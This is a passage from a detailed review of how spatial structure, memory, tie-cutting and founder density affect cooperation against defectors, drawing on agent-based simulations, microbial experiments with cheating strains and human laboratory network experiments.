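This is weak evidence about an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoffs in this model change with the share of cooperators. When everyone cooperates, a player earns more by defecting. As cooperation declines, the payoffs gradually reverse, and in a well-mixed population cooperators earn more once they are fewer than half. The payoffs therefore help cooperators recover whenever they become rare, wherever they started. A well-mixed population settles at 50% cooperators, so the grid reduced cooperation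 here.

The same study shows that the initial number of cooperators can affect the outcome even when their initial placement does not. In its snowdrift game with T = 4.5, the block and random starts again led to the same kind of mixture. But runs that began with few cooperators ended with about 2% cooperating, compared with about 15% for runs that began with more.

### When the start decides the outcome

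The starting share can also have a lasting effect in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Yang and colleagues simulated unconditional imitation on a grid with four neighbours, with one random agent updating at a time. They looked for the starting share above which a cluster of cooperators would span the grid:

| T | Starting share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | 75.5% |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | No defectors at all |
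| 3/2 to 2 | 95.5% |
| Above 2 | No defectors at all |

When T was between 4/3 and 3/2, a single defector at the start was enough to break a grid of cooperators into many small clusters. When T was above 2, a single defector eliminated cooperation. In the other two ranges of T, a cluster of cooperators that spanned the grid could survive if a large enough majority cooperated at the start.

These thresholds concern the largest cluster, not the survival of cooperation. When T was below 4/3, more than half the population still cooperated at the threshold, but in many separate clusters. Yang and colleagues placed the initial cooperators at random, so a higher starting share meant both more cooperators and larger clusters. Their results show that initial conditions matter, but not whether the greater numbers or the larger clusters were responsible.

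Empty sites can also preserve the effects of the starting arrangement. Szabó and Fáth describe grids with so many sites removed that the population breaks into separate pieces. Cooperators survive in some pieces and defectors in others, so the final shares depend on where each strategy began. A community that forms early in an isolated piece can remain cooperative indefinitely, but it cannot spread to other pieces.

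How agents respond to low payoffs may matter more than whether the starting conditions favour defectors. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, agents consider a new strategy only if their payoff falls below the level they aspire to. With suitable aspirations, cooperators could end up well ahead of defectors even when the starting arrangement was set up to strongly favour defectors. Dissatisfied defectors would consider switching, while satisfied cooperators kept cooperating.

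### Early clusters that dissolve

In a simulation of ancient settlements, clusters of cooperators formed early but did not last. Vasellini, Ferrandino and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Behavior in Pre-State Societies*, modelled people living around Aksum, in what is now northern Ethiopia. Agents moved across a map based on archaeological surveys, gathered resources and had offspring, who inherited their parents' tendency to contribute to a common good.

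Contributions mattered only near the early settlement sites. Cooperators there gave a fixed share of their resources, such as 10%. If the total reached a threshold, the surrounding soil became more fertile for everyone, including agents who gave nothing. The threshold rose with the number of agents nearby and their resources. If a later total fell below the threshold, the soil gradually lost its extra fertility.

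Clusters of cooperators formed around two of the sites but disappeared by the end, and defectors made successful joint efforts impossible. Some cooperators survived elsewhere on the map, where nobody had to contribute and cooperators behaved exactly like defectors. Counting the remaining cooperators would therefore overstate how much cooperation was left.

Vasellini and colleagues attribute the decline to population growth, which eventually made it profitable not to contribute. The movement rule was probably another cause. Agents looked for fertile land, so a successful community attracted both cooperators and defectors, and nothing stopped the defectors from settling among its members.

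The study concludes that lasting cooperation in large societies probably requires a central authority. Its model has no such authority, so it shows only that cooperation failed without one under these rules. It also did not compare communities that formed before defectors arrived with communities that faced them from the start. It does show that a cluster's early success can contribute to its later collapse, by supporting a larger population and making its land more attractive to defectors.

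## Models in which agents remember partners or cut ties

In most of the models so far, cooperators help every neighbour, including defectors. An agent that notices defection can protect itself by withholding help or by ending the relationship. Conditional cooperators withhold help unless their partners cooperated before. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

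### How small a cluster of tit-for-tat players can be

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published the classic account of how reciprocators could spread among defectors. Axelrod recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that after tit-for-tat had won two computer tournaments, he worked out how a small cluster of reciprocators could establish itself, then invited Hamilton to develop the biological implications.

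Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with a 90% chance after each round that they will play another. They then play ten rounds on average. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the expected totals are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A tit-for-tat player earns | 30 | 9 |
| A defector earns | 14 | 10 |

A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so its total is only one point less than a defector earns against another defector.

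Suppose a few tit-for-tat players enter a large population of defectors and have a share p of their meetings with one another. They average 30p + 9(1 − p), while the defectors, who hardly ever meet them, average 10. The tit-for-tat players do better when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If partners play two rounds on average, p must exceed one fifth. If the median relationship lasts 200 rounds, it is enough for about one in 580 of their meetings to be with each other.

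The donation game shows how much memory contributes. With b = 5 and c = 1, the share had to exceed 20% for unconditional cooperators. If w is the chance of another round, tit-for-tat players need

p > c / [c + (b − c)/(1 − w)]

This gives the same 20% when partners never meet again (w = 0), but only 1/41, or 2.4%, when w = 0.9. The requirement falls because a tit-for-tat player loses c to each defector only once.

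Tit-for-tat players also need the cluster only while they are rare. With Axelrod's payoffs, they outscore defectors even in a well-mixed population once they make up more than 1/17 (about 5.9%) of it.

### Why a cluster of defectors cannot do the same

Axelrod called a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect. He argued that if a lone newcomer cannot outscore a population using a nice strategy, a cluster of the same newcomers cannot either. By contrast, a population of defectors can keep out tit-for-tat players who arrive one at a time but not those who arrive in a cluster.

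In the example, defectors earn 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 10 from each other. With any mix of partners, they average at most 14, far below the 30 that the established players earn. Clustering lowers their average because they meet each other more often.

The general proof works the same way. A newcomer's average lies between what it earns from the established players and what it earns from other newcomers. By assumption, the first amount is no more than the established players earn from each other. Nor is the second, because two agents using the same strategy cannot average more than R per round, as long as 2R is greater than T + S. (Otherwise, they could do better by taking turns exploiting each other.)

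The argument applies only to nice strategies that can already keep out a lone defector, which unconditional cooperators cannot do. Tit-for-tat can, but only if partners are likely enough to meet again. With these payoffs, the probability of this, w, must be at least 2/3 for tit-for-tat to keep out every kind of lone newcomer. Below 2/3, an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating does better than tit-for-tat, and below 1/2, an agent that always defects does too.

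The newcomers must also be rare. In a well-mixed population, defectors score higher than tit-for-tat players if so many defectors arrive that tit-for-tat players fall below 1/17 of the population.

Mistakes weaken the protection further. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) calculate that two tit-for-tat players who make even very rare mistakes cooperate only half the time over a long relationship, because each accidental defection provokes another. When there are no defectors or mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so they can become more common by chance, and later defectors can then exploit them.

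Axelrod extended the analysis to a grid where each agent has four neighbours and copies the most successful one. With the payoffs above, a lone defector averages 14 per neighbour. The tit-for-tat players beside it average 24.75, and those further away average 30. No agent copies the defector, and the defector switches to tit-for-tat. On Nowak and May's grid, by contrast, a lone defector among unconditional cooperators converts all its neighbours at any temptation above 1.

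But memory may not help if relationships are short. In one of Axelrod's examples, with w = 1/3, T = 56, R = 29, P = 6 and S = 0, a lone defector averages 59 per neighbour, while tit-for-tat players with no defecting neighbours average 43.5. Defectors then spread across the grid in an intricate pattern, leaving islands of cooperators.

### Help that passes from neighbour to neighbour

Tit-for-tat requires an agent to remember what each partner did. *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks* (van Doorn and Taborsky, 2011) studies a simpler rule, under which an agent helps anyone after receiving help from someone. Experimenters have found this behaviour in people and rats. The rule requires little memory, but agents who follow it cannot single out defectors and refuse to help them.

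In the model, a cooperator starts a chain by helping a random neighbour. The cooperator loses c and the neighbour gains b. If the neighbour is also a cooperator, it helps one of its own neighbours, chosen at random, and so on. The chain ends when it reaches a defector, which keeps the benefit. After many chains, agents reproduce according to their payoffs, and their offspring take random positions on the network. This random placement prevents the clustering of related cooperators that protected them in the models in earlier sections.

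A cooperator benefits if chains come back to it. If a chain that reaches a cooperator returns to it m more times on average before ending, the cooperator loses c a total of m + 1 times and gains b a total of m times. Van Doorn and Taborsky's approximate condition for cooperators to do better than defectors is bm > c(m + 1). With b = 5 and c = 1, m must exceed 1/4.

When cooperators are rare, a chain of help is most likely to return to a helper directly from the agent who was just helped. That agent must be a cooperator and happen to choose its helper. If a share f of the population cooperates and everyone has k neighbours, the chance of this is about f/k, so having fewer neighbours helps cooperators spread.

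Communities make little difference at this stage. They mainly help chains return by longer routes, such as around a triangle, which require at least two other cooperators. If f is the fraction of cooperators, the chance of finding two is proportional to f², which is tiny when f is small.

### Why communities delay the arrival at a defector

When defectors are rare, whether cooperators earn more than defectors depends on how long a chain takes to reach a defector. For example, suppose a population has 99 cooperators and one defector, with b = 5 and c = 1. If each cooperator starts one chain, all 99 chains end at the defector, which earns 495. If a chain has L acts of help on average, the average cooperator gives help L times and receives it L − 1 times. It therefore earns 4L − 5, which is more than the defector earns if L exceeds 125.

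In a well-mixed population, L is only 99. The next calculation compares this with two fully linked communities of 50, joined by a single link between two cooperators:

| | Well-mixed population | Two communities |
|---|---|---|
| The defector earns | 495 | 495 |
| Cooperators in its community average | 391 | 391 |
| Cooperators in the other community average | – | about 10,600 |

The defector still does better than the cooperators around it. Only the other community is safe, because chains circulate there for a very long time before crossing the link. Van Doorn and Taborsky show the same pattern on a less extreme network of two communities.

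Selection favours cooperators in this case because all agents compete with each other for places in the next generation, so the second community's high payoffs lower the defector's chance of getting one. If agents instead copied their neighbours, the defector could still spread through its own community.

To test the effect of communities, van Doorn and Taborsky simulated networks of 128 agents with six neighbours each. They started with dense groups of 16 and replaced some of the links inside groups with links between groups. On the network with the strongest communities, selection favoured cooperators at a smaller share of the population than on the other networks. Long-distance links made cooperation harder because they gave more agents the chance to exploit each act of help.

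Hubs create short routes across a network, so chains reach defectors sooner. Van Doorn and Taborsky therefore expect scale-free networks to be bad for this kind of cooperation, which differs from the prediction about hubs in the simulations of agents without memory. They note that cooperators can still spread on scale-free networks if offspring settle near their parents and occupy hubs.

They also examined 19 recorded networks of vertebrates, from fish to primates. On almost all of them, chains would take longer to reach a randomly chosen animal than on random networks with similar numbers of links. One exception was a colony of Bechstein's bats with two clear communities. The only bat connecting them also had the most links in the colony, so chains could easily cross from one community to the other. Dividing a population into communities may therefore offer little protection if a hub connects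 them.

### How long established cooperators last

One of these networks links 62 bottlenose dolphins to their preferred companions. Cooperators needed to make up 44% of the population before selection favoured them when b/c was 10, 71% when it was 5, and 92% when it was 2.5. These are high thresholds for a strategy that starts with one agent.

Van Doorn and Taborsky ran simulations on this network with b/c = 5 and a one-in-10,000 chance that each offspring would switch strategy. The population usually consisted almost entirely of cooperators or almost entirely of defectors. Cooperators took an average of about 11,400 generations to replace defectors, while defectors took about 37,300 to replace cooperators. Help is much more frequent when cooperators are common, which increases payoff differences and makes it harder for defectors to spread by chance.

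This supports the claim that established cooperators are harder to displace. But the model places everyone at random in each generation, so their advantage comes from their numbers. The model doesn't show that cooperators benefit from having had time to form clusters.

### Why smaller groups can help or harm

Dividing a population into groups can also weaken cooperation among agents with memory. Murase and colleagues simulated 120 agents, arranged in anything from one well-mixed group to 60 pairs. Agents played the donation game indefinitely with every other member of their group and occasionally made mistakes. They could use any of the 16 strategies that respond in a fixed way to the previous round. They usually copied members of their own group, less often outsiders, and very rarely tried a random strategy.

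With c = 1, pairs cooperated more than the well-mixed population when b was 1.5 but less when b was 3. When b was 6, almost everyone cooperated in both.

Splitting the population gives cooperative groups an advantage over other groups, as in Pires and Broom's model. But it also makes agents compete mainly with the few others they play against. In a pair, the agent that earns more is more likely to be copied, even if both earn little.

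At b = 3, nearly everyone in the well-mixed population came to use win-stay lose-shift. An agent using this strategy repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and changes it if its partner defected. A newcomer that cooperates only after both players defected averages 5/3 per round against a win-stay lose-shift player, who gets 1/3. In a large group, this doesn't help the newcomer, because most win-stay lose-shift players meet each other and earn 2. In a pair, however, the newcomer's only competitor is the partner it exploited, so it is likely to take over. Unconditional defectors can then displace the newcomer's strategy.

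When b is 1.5, being in a pair helps tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player and a defector earn the same over a long game, so each is equally likely to convert the other. Once both partners use tit-for-tat, they earn more than a pair of defectors, and outsiders copy them. A single tit-for-tat player took over an entire population of pairs about half the time, compared with 18% of the time in a well-mixed population.

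Murase and colleagues also studied agents that try random strategies about as often as they copy outsiders. Pairs of these agents cooperated about half the time, almost regardless of b. Defection often arose inside a cooperative pair, so limited contact with outsiders did not protect against it.

They contrast their results with a model of repeated games by Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, in which greater assortment always seemed to increase cooperation. That model directly varied how often agents met others with the same strategy. Splitting a population into groups also changes whom each agent competes with, which may explain the different result.

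### Stable links without overlapping neighbourhoods

Keeping the same neighbours may matter more than having neighbours who know each other. In *Beyond Geography*, Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen (2002) simulated 256 agents with four neighbours each. In every period, neighbours played four-round Prisoner's Dilemma games with the same payoffs as in Axelrod's calculation. An agent's strategy consisted of its chances of cooperating in the first round, after its partner cooperated, and after its partner defected. Each agent then copied its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had done better, with some errors in comparing scores and copying strategies.

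They ran each of three arrangements 30 times for 2,500 periods. The average score per round could range from 1, if everyone defected, to 3, if everyone cooperated:

| Network | Average score | Runs that ever reached 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2.557 | 30 |
| Random network with fixed links | 2.575 | 30 |
| Random network with new links each period | 1.098 | 1 |

On both networks with fixed links, agents reached an average of 2.3 within about 25 periods and stayed above it more than 99% of the time. When links kept changing, only one run reached that level, after 1,923 periods, and it immediately fell back.

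This is strong evidence that lasting links matter in this model, but weaker evidence about triangles, because a grid where each agent has four neighbours contains none. The grid does have overlapping neighbourhoods, because two diagonally adjacent agents share two neighbours. Axelrod and colleagues therefore showed that cooperators could do without this overlap, but they did not test whether adding triangles would help.

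Memory alone cannot explain the benefit of fixed links, because agents remembered a partner's moves only within a four-round game. Fixed links also kept agents next to those who had copied them. When links changed every period, clusters of cooperators occasionally formed, but the next reshuffling broke them up.

### Cutting ties with defectors

Links can change without destroying cooperation if agents choose which ones to end. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, simulated agents who occupied some of the sites on a grid and initially had links to everyone on adjacent sites. Half began as cooperators. After playing its neighbours, an agent could copy one of them, with better-earning neighbours more likely to serve as models. It then reacted to any defectors around it in one of two ways:

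- Rewirers cut a link to a defector and replaced it with a link to a random agent anywhere in the population.
- Migrants moved to a random empty site and formed links with everyone beside it.

Both reactions became more likely as the number of defecting neighbours rose. Each agent kept the same type of reaction even if it switched between cooperation and defection.

Cooperators died out when everyone was a migrant, but cooperation reached intermediate or high levels when everyone was a rewirer. Cooperation did best in populations with both migrants and rewirers, where cooperators took over almost completely under a wide range of conditions, even when the temptation to defect was fairly high. But if too few sites were occupied, cooperation never rose much above its starting level.

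Migration alone probably failed because moving to random sites mixed the population and broke up clusters. In the simulations by Wu, Fu and Wang (2011) described earlier, agents moved only to nearby sites, and moving away from defectors helped cooperators gather. A few migrants among many rewirers may help because some agents can completely escape a neighbourhood of defectors without disrupting everyone else's links.

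Zhang and colleagues found that cooperators ended up linked mostly to other cooperators if enough agents were rewirers. Where cooperation did well, cooperators also had many links. These clusters protected their members because defectors outside them had few cooperators to exploit.

Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, used a more gradual rule. Each of 1,000 agents had a level of trust in every neighbour, which started at 0.5 and changed with the payoffs from that relationship. An agent with low average trust was more likely to drop a neighbour. Cooperation again became possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents using the same strategy formed stable, densely linked clusters.

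### When clustering results from protection

On a fixed network, cooperators in a cluster can have less contact with defectors because of their positions in the network. When agents can cut ties, cooperators also form clusters by avoiding defectors.

Zhang and colleagues' rewiring rule would produce this pattern even if nobody changed strategy. Links between two cooperators last because neither partner cuts them. A cooperator linked to a defector eventually cuts the link and tries new partners until it finds another cooperator. A link between two defectors can become a link between a defector and a cooperator, which the cooperator then cuts. With enough cooperators available, every link would eventually join two of them. If half the population cooperated, the cooperators would end up with twice the original average number of links, and the defectors would have none.

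This process does not depend on payoffs. Dense clusters of cooperators at the end of such a simulation could therefore have formed because cooperators refused to deal with defectors, so they are not evidence that density protected the cooperators. Once the clusters exist, they may also provide further protection.

Some of the clustering may come from the rule for choosing new partners, whatever strategies the agents use. In Pestelacci and colleagues' model, agents who replaced a link favoured others already close to them on the network, and linking to a neighbour's neighbour creates a triangle.

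Zhang and colleagues did not run two tests that could separate the effect of clustering from the effect of cutting ties. The first would let clusters form, stop all rewiring and then plant defectors inside the clusters. If cooperation survived, the arrangement of links would be enough to protect it. The second would shuffle everyone's position but let agents continue to cut ties. If cooperation recovered in the second test but collapsed in the first, it would depend mainly on the ability to drop defectors.

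The same problem affects recorded animal networks. Van Doorn and Taborsky treated these networks as fixed but point out that animals may have shaped them by choosing cooperative companions. A community full of cooperators could then have formed because its members had already excluded defectors.

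## Microbial experiments with cheats in mixed and structured cultures

In a recorded animal network, a cluster of cooperators may either cause protection against defectors or result from it. With microbes, researchers can choose the arrangement. Many microbes release products that take resources to make and help the cells around them, such as enzymes that digest food outside the cell. Deleting the gene for such a product turns a cooperator into a defector, which microbiologists usually call a cheat. Researchers can mix the two strains at a known ratio, then grow some of the mixture in a shaken flask and some on a surface, where daughter cells stay beside their parents. The product reaches whichever cells are nearby, so any clusters that form do not result from cooperators cutting ties with defectors.

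### Yeast spreading into empty space

Yeast cells cannot easily take in sucrose. They make an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into simpler sugars, which neighbouring cells can also absorb. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) grew yeast that makes invertase together with a strain that lacks the gene for it.

Van Dyken and colleagues first had to make sure that the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In some growth media the rarer strain has the advantage, as in the snowdrift game, so cooperators would survive without clustering. The researchers therefore chose a medium in which defectors could also grow alone, though more slowly. They then added a drug that slows growth and made the defectors resistant to it, which let them set the cooperators' growth disadvantage by changing the dose.

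In shaken liquid with the drug, the cooperators' share fell from every starting level, even though they grew faster than defectors when each strain was grown alone. On agar, droplets containing 1% to 99% cooperators grew into colonies over a week. The cooperators' share at first fell about as fast as in liquid, but then rose as the colonies spread. It rose even from a starting level of 1%, over a range of costs. On glucose, which needs no digestion, it fell when the drug was present, so the cooperators' success on sucrose depended on the benefit of invertase.

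The early decline and later recovery resemble the enduring and expanding periods in simulations. On agar, the clusters form because only a few cells at the edge of a colony give rise to the cells that occupy new ground. By chance, some stretches of the edge come to contain a single strain, and its descendants fill a wedge-shaped sector. Sectors of cooperators advance faster than sectors of defectors and widen as the defector sectors narrow.

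Van Dyken and colleagues give formulas for these speeds, with b and c as fractions of the baseline growth rate. If an edge of only defectors advances at speed v, an edge of only cooperators advances at v√(1 + b − c). Defectors can spread into the cooperators' territory from behind at v√c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the cooperators' edge moves at 1.18v and the defectors behind it move at 0.32v.

The cooperators at the edge therefore escape defectors but do not keep them out of the territory behind. In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) also found that yeast cooperators became more common at an advancing front and could "outrun" a wave of defectors. But Van Dyken and colleagues point out that this protection ends when the expansion does, and in their experiments defectors had already multiplied in the interior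 of the colonies.

According to the same formulas, even a strain that harms its neighbours can stay ahead of its competitors if it happens to occupy the whole front. Van Dyken and colleagues therefore simulated expansion along a single line, where no sectors compete side by side. Cooperators took over the front no more often than chance would predict, and less often as the cost of cooperating rose. They did much better in two dimensions, where faster sectors could spread into empty ground before their neighbours reached it.

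### Fewer founders and larger patches

If the first cells on a surface are far apart, cooperators can also form patches before they touch any defectors, because each founder divides many times before its descendants meet another founder's. Experiments that start with widely spaced cells are the closest physical test of whether clustering before exposure to defectors helps cooperators.

Van Gestel and colleagues (2014) studied cooperators and defectors in *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that releases a sticky matrix that helps its colony spread towards fresh food. They simulated almost 10,000 combinations of settings, running each ten times. Each simulation began with between 5 and 500 founders near the centre of a surface, on average half of them matrix producers and half defectors, and growth stopped at about 1,500 cells. Five founders would leave an average of 300 descendants each, but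 500 founders would leave only three each, too few to form a patch with a sheltered interior. Producers gained on defectors only when there were relatively few founders, and only if making the matrix was a small enough burden and the matrix helped the colony spread enough.

They also grew real colonies for three days from five founder densities, each a tenth of the one before. *Bacillus* behaved much as the model predicted. According to the review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, starting with sparser founders separated the strains more and reduced exploitation of the matrix producers.

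These results support the claim about timing, but they do not show whether cooperators benefit from their arrangement or their numbers. An isolated patch of matrix producers can spread further than an isolated patch of defectors, so cooperators may be both more numerous and better clustered when the two meet. An experiment could separate these effects by letting sparse colonies grow until their patches touch, then scraping up half of them and spreading the same cells at random on fresh surfaces. If the undisturbed cooperators did better under otherwise similar conditions, their arrangement would be the likely reason.

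The benefit also depends on when growth stops. In the model, a colony that could grow forever would eventually form patches even if it started from many founders. Starting with few founders matters because food or space runs out before a dense mixture can separate.

Separation can also protect strains that don't cooperate. In *Founder cell configuration drives competitive outcome within colony biofilms*, Eigentler, Kalamara and colleagues (2022) used models and experiments with *B. subtilis* to show that both the density and the positions of founder cells affect the outcome of competition. When founders were sparse, strains mainly raced to occupy space, even if they could attack each other. The review *Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms* similarly concludes that low founder densities can help a weak competitor survive. A patch of defectors may also benefit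 from isolation, much as communities with few outside links can preserve defection in simulations.

### When the product leaves the patch

Shaking a culture breaks up clusters of cells and also spreads the product that cooperators release. Shaken and still cultures therefore differ both in which cells are neighbors and in how far the product travels from the cell that made it. Drescher, Nadell and colleagues (2014), in *Solutions to the Public Goods Dilemma in Bacterial Biofilms*, found that how far the product travels can determine whether cheats outcompete cooperators.

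They studied the cholera bacterium, which releases enzymes that break down chitin, the tough material in crab and shrimp shells, into sugars. Defectors lacked the genes for the two main enzymes. The strains competed on flakes of chitin in four kinds of culture:

| Culture | Cooperators rare at the start | Cooperators common at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Shaken | Slight gain | Loss |
| Still, ordinary biofilm | Gain | Loss |
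| Still, thick biofilm | Gain | Gain |
| Flowing water | Gain | Gain |

In the shaken cultures, cooperators that started above 20% of the population grew 4.1% more slowly than defectors. At that rate, their share would fall from 50% to about 43% in ten generations. A strain that made inactive versions of the enzymes grew no faster than the cooperators, which confirmed that the slower growth came from making the enzymes.

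Still water helped cooperators only when they were rare, which could allow the two strains to coexist. Defectors could still exploit cooperators when Drescher and colleagues spaced the founding cells about 350 micrometres apart on average, hundreds of times the length of a typical bacterium. The sugars diffused throughout the chamber in less than five hours, while the competition lasted 180 hours. Defectors that could not swim also did well, because the sugars diffused to them.

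Cooperators won from every starting share when both strains carried a mutation that produced thick biofilms. The cells in a thick layer consume nearly all the sugar before it can escape. In Drescher and colleagues' model, increasing the biofilm from one layer of cells to five cuts the escaping sugar about 100,000-fold. Thick biofilms also kept the strains further apart, so this result alone does not show whether the reduced escape of sugar or the greater separation mattered more. The flow experiments help answer this, because cooperators could win there even in thin biofilms. Moving water carried away sugar that would otherwise have reached distant defectors, while the cells closest to the enzymes could still take some up.

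This differs from the founder experiments with *Bacillus*, where sparse founders were enough. A patch protects its members only if most of the benefit stays inside it. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (2025) describes this effect as partial privatisation, because the biofilm slows diffusion and gives producers first access to what they release.

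Cooperators can also evolve to keep more of what they produce without forming a patch. In Raj and Saini (2024), *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, yeast cooperators grew alongside defectors for about 200 generations and became more common. In every line, the cooperators had duplicated stretches of DNA, which probably helped them take up more of the sugars they released. But the more of the benefit a cell keeps, the less its behaviour resembles cooperation in a donation game, where the partner gets all of the benefit.

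### Competition among relatives

Even if all the benefit stays inside a patch, cooperators gain nothing when their only competitors are the relatives they help. Clustering usually increases both help from relatives and competition with them, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

In 2004, biologists varied relatedness in populations of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases molecules to collect scarce iron. Each population occupied 12 tubes and began with half cooperators and half defectors, which did not make the main iron-collecting molecule. The researchers started each tube from a single clone, the descendants of one cell, so that cells would help relatives. For lower relatedness, they used two clones per tube.

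They also varied the scale of competition. In some populations, they pooled all the tubes before choosing cells for the next round, so tubes with more growth contributed more cells. In others, every tube contributed equally, regardless of growth.

Suppose six tubes contain only cooperators, six contain only defectors, and the cooperators grow to three times the defectors' density. Pooling the tubes raises the cooperators' share from 50% to 75% in one round. If each tube instead contributes the same number of cells to the pool, the share stays at 50%, even though assortment is perfect.

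The experiment ran for six rounds, or about 42 generations, with four populations in each of the four conditions. Single clones and pooling each helped cooperators, though single clones helped less when every tube contributed equally. Cooperators increased significantly only when single clones and pooling were combined. Defectors increased in two of the other conditions, and there was no significant change in the fourth.

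This helps explain why expansion mattered in the yeast experiments. In a growing colony, the descendants of successful cooperators can spread onto empty ground instead of competing only among themselves. The simulations along a single line removed the competition between neighbouring sectors, and the cooperators lost their advantage.

### Defectors that arise inside a patch

A wide gap between founders cannot keep out a defector that arises by mutation among the cooperators' descendants, because such a mutant starts out surrounded by cooperators. Andersen, Ghoul and colleagues, in *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation*, note that a single such mutant can eventually eliminate cooperation from a population. They followed *P. aeruginosa* in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis and found that the bacteria survived but replaced their cooperative way of obtaining iron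 with a private one.

Popat, Crusz and colleagues (2012), in *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms*, found that *P. aeruginosa* defectors exploited cooperators within biofilms and reduced population growth more there than in free-floating cultures. These defectors did not take part in the chemical signalling that controls the release of shared products.

Range expansion can make cooperation less stable. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues let bacteria evolve through repeated cycles of spreading across a solid surface. The cells cooperate by releasing a slippery substance that helps the colony swarm. Defectors invaded the swarming populations but not the well-mixed liquid ones, and eventually the colonies released too little of the substance to spread well.

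Luo and colleagues propose that spreading prolongs cooperative swarming, which gives defectors more to exploit. Surface and liquid cultures therefore differed in how much the cells cooperated as well as in how they were arranged. The result shows that real environments can change the game along with the network. It does not contradict the payoff calculations for clusters, because those hold the cost and benefit fixed. In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) saw the game change within a single environment, becoming a Prisoner's Dilemma in well-mixed flasks of *E. coli* only after a time. Cooperators and defectors coexisted more stably in tiny structured habitats.

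### From cells to agents that copy strategies

Cell division and copying can produce similar clusters, because a daughter cell settles beside its parent and an agent that copies a neighbour ends up with that neighbour's strategy. The findings about local competition also closely resemble the theorems, in which death-birth updating favours cooperators more than birth-death updating does because cooperators seldom compete with the neighbours they help under death-birth updating.

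How far the benefit spreads also matters on networks. In most network models, help reaches only an agent's immediate neighbours, so a small cluster can keep much of it. If agents several links away could also use the help, the cluster would need to be larger or have some way to limit access. Clusters of a single type may also be the wrong arrangement when cooperators provide different things. In Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013), *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, yeast strains exchanged two essential nutrients, and a spatial environment favoured them over defectors. The review *Impact of spatial distribution on the development of mutualism in microbes* notes that strains exchanging goods tend to intermix as they grow.

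The advantage of spreading into empty territory carries over less well to a network where every node already has an agent. Cooperators there can spread only if other agents switch strategy, and a community surrounded by defectors has no empty territory to expand into.

Copying can also spread defection much faster than reproduction does. In Drescher and colleagues' shaken cultures, defectors grew about 4% faster, so they would need roughly 24 generations to double in number relative to cooperators. On Nowak and May's grid, a lone defector among cooperators becomes nine in a single round. A patch of cells may therefore have time to grow or spread while a defector inside it is still rare, but a community of agents who copy their best-earning neighbour may not. However, a defecting agent can return to cooperation as soon as it has a more successful cooperating neighbour, while a cell that has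 lost the gene for a shared product usually cannot get it back.

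## Laboratory experiments with people

Simulated agents follow an update rule that the programmer chose, but experimenters can only infer people's rules from their choices. In most of the following experiments, anonymous players sat at computers, earned real money and chose one action per round, which applied to all their neighbours.

### Fixed lattices and networks with hubs

The experiment in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) closely followed Nowak and May's model. It placed 169 students on a 13×13 grid whose opposite edges joined up, with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector who met a cooperator earned 10 cents, and all other payoffs were zero, so the temptation T was 10/7, or about 1.43. Under unconditional imitation, even a 2×2 block of cooperators grows at this temptation, and cooperators confine a lone defector.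 When Grujić and colleagues simulated this rule on the same grid, cooperation either died out or ended close to 100%, depending on the starting arrangement.

The students did neither. Just over half cooperated at first, but cooperation fell for about 25 rounds and then stayed low. In a second phase, the researchers moved everyone to a new position before each round, and cooperation fluctuated around 20%. In a third phase, with fixed positions again, cooperation started at 32% and soon fell to about 20%.

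Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs with 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. They put 625 on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network with hubs, where players had between two and 16 neighbours. Everyone first played with fixed neighbours and then with neighbours who changed every round. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who repeated the experiment with AI agents, give these averages for the human players:

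| Network | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Network with hubs | 40.5% | 32.2% |

Cooperation was about eight percentage points higher with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones, but this is weak evidence that the network protected cooperators. The fixed phase came first. About 60% cooperated when the game was new, and this fell to about 30% before the reshuffled phase began. The early rounds therefore raised the average for fixed neighbours.

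*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* points out that these two large experiments used the same players in both treatments. It compared a spatial game with a non-spatial one and found no significant difference in cooperation or in how players changed their choices.

Hubs did not help cooperation either, although simulations had suggested they would. Those simulations compared total payoffs, whereas Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed players their neighbours' payoffs per link, so a hub would not have looked especially successful. Players with more neighbours were not clearly more or less cooperative, but the network had too few large hubs for a precise comparison.

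### What people respond to

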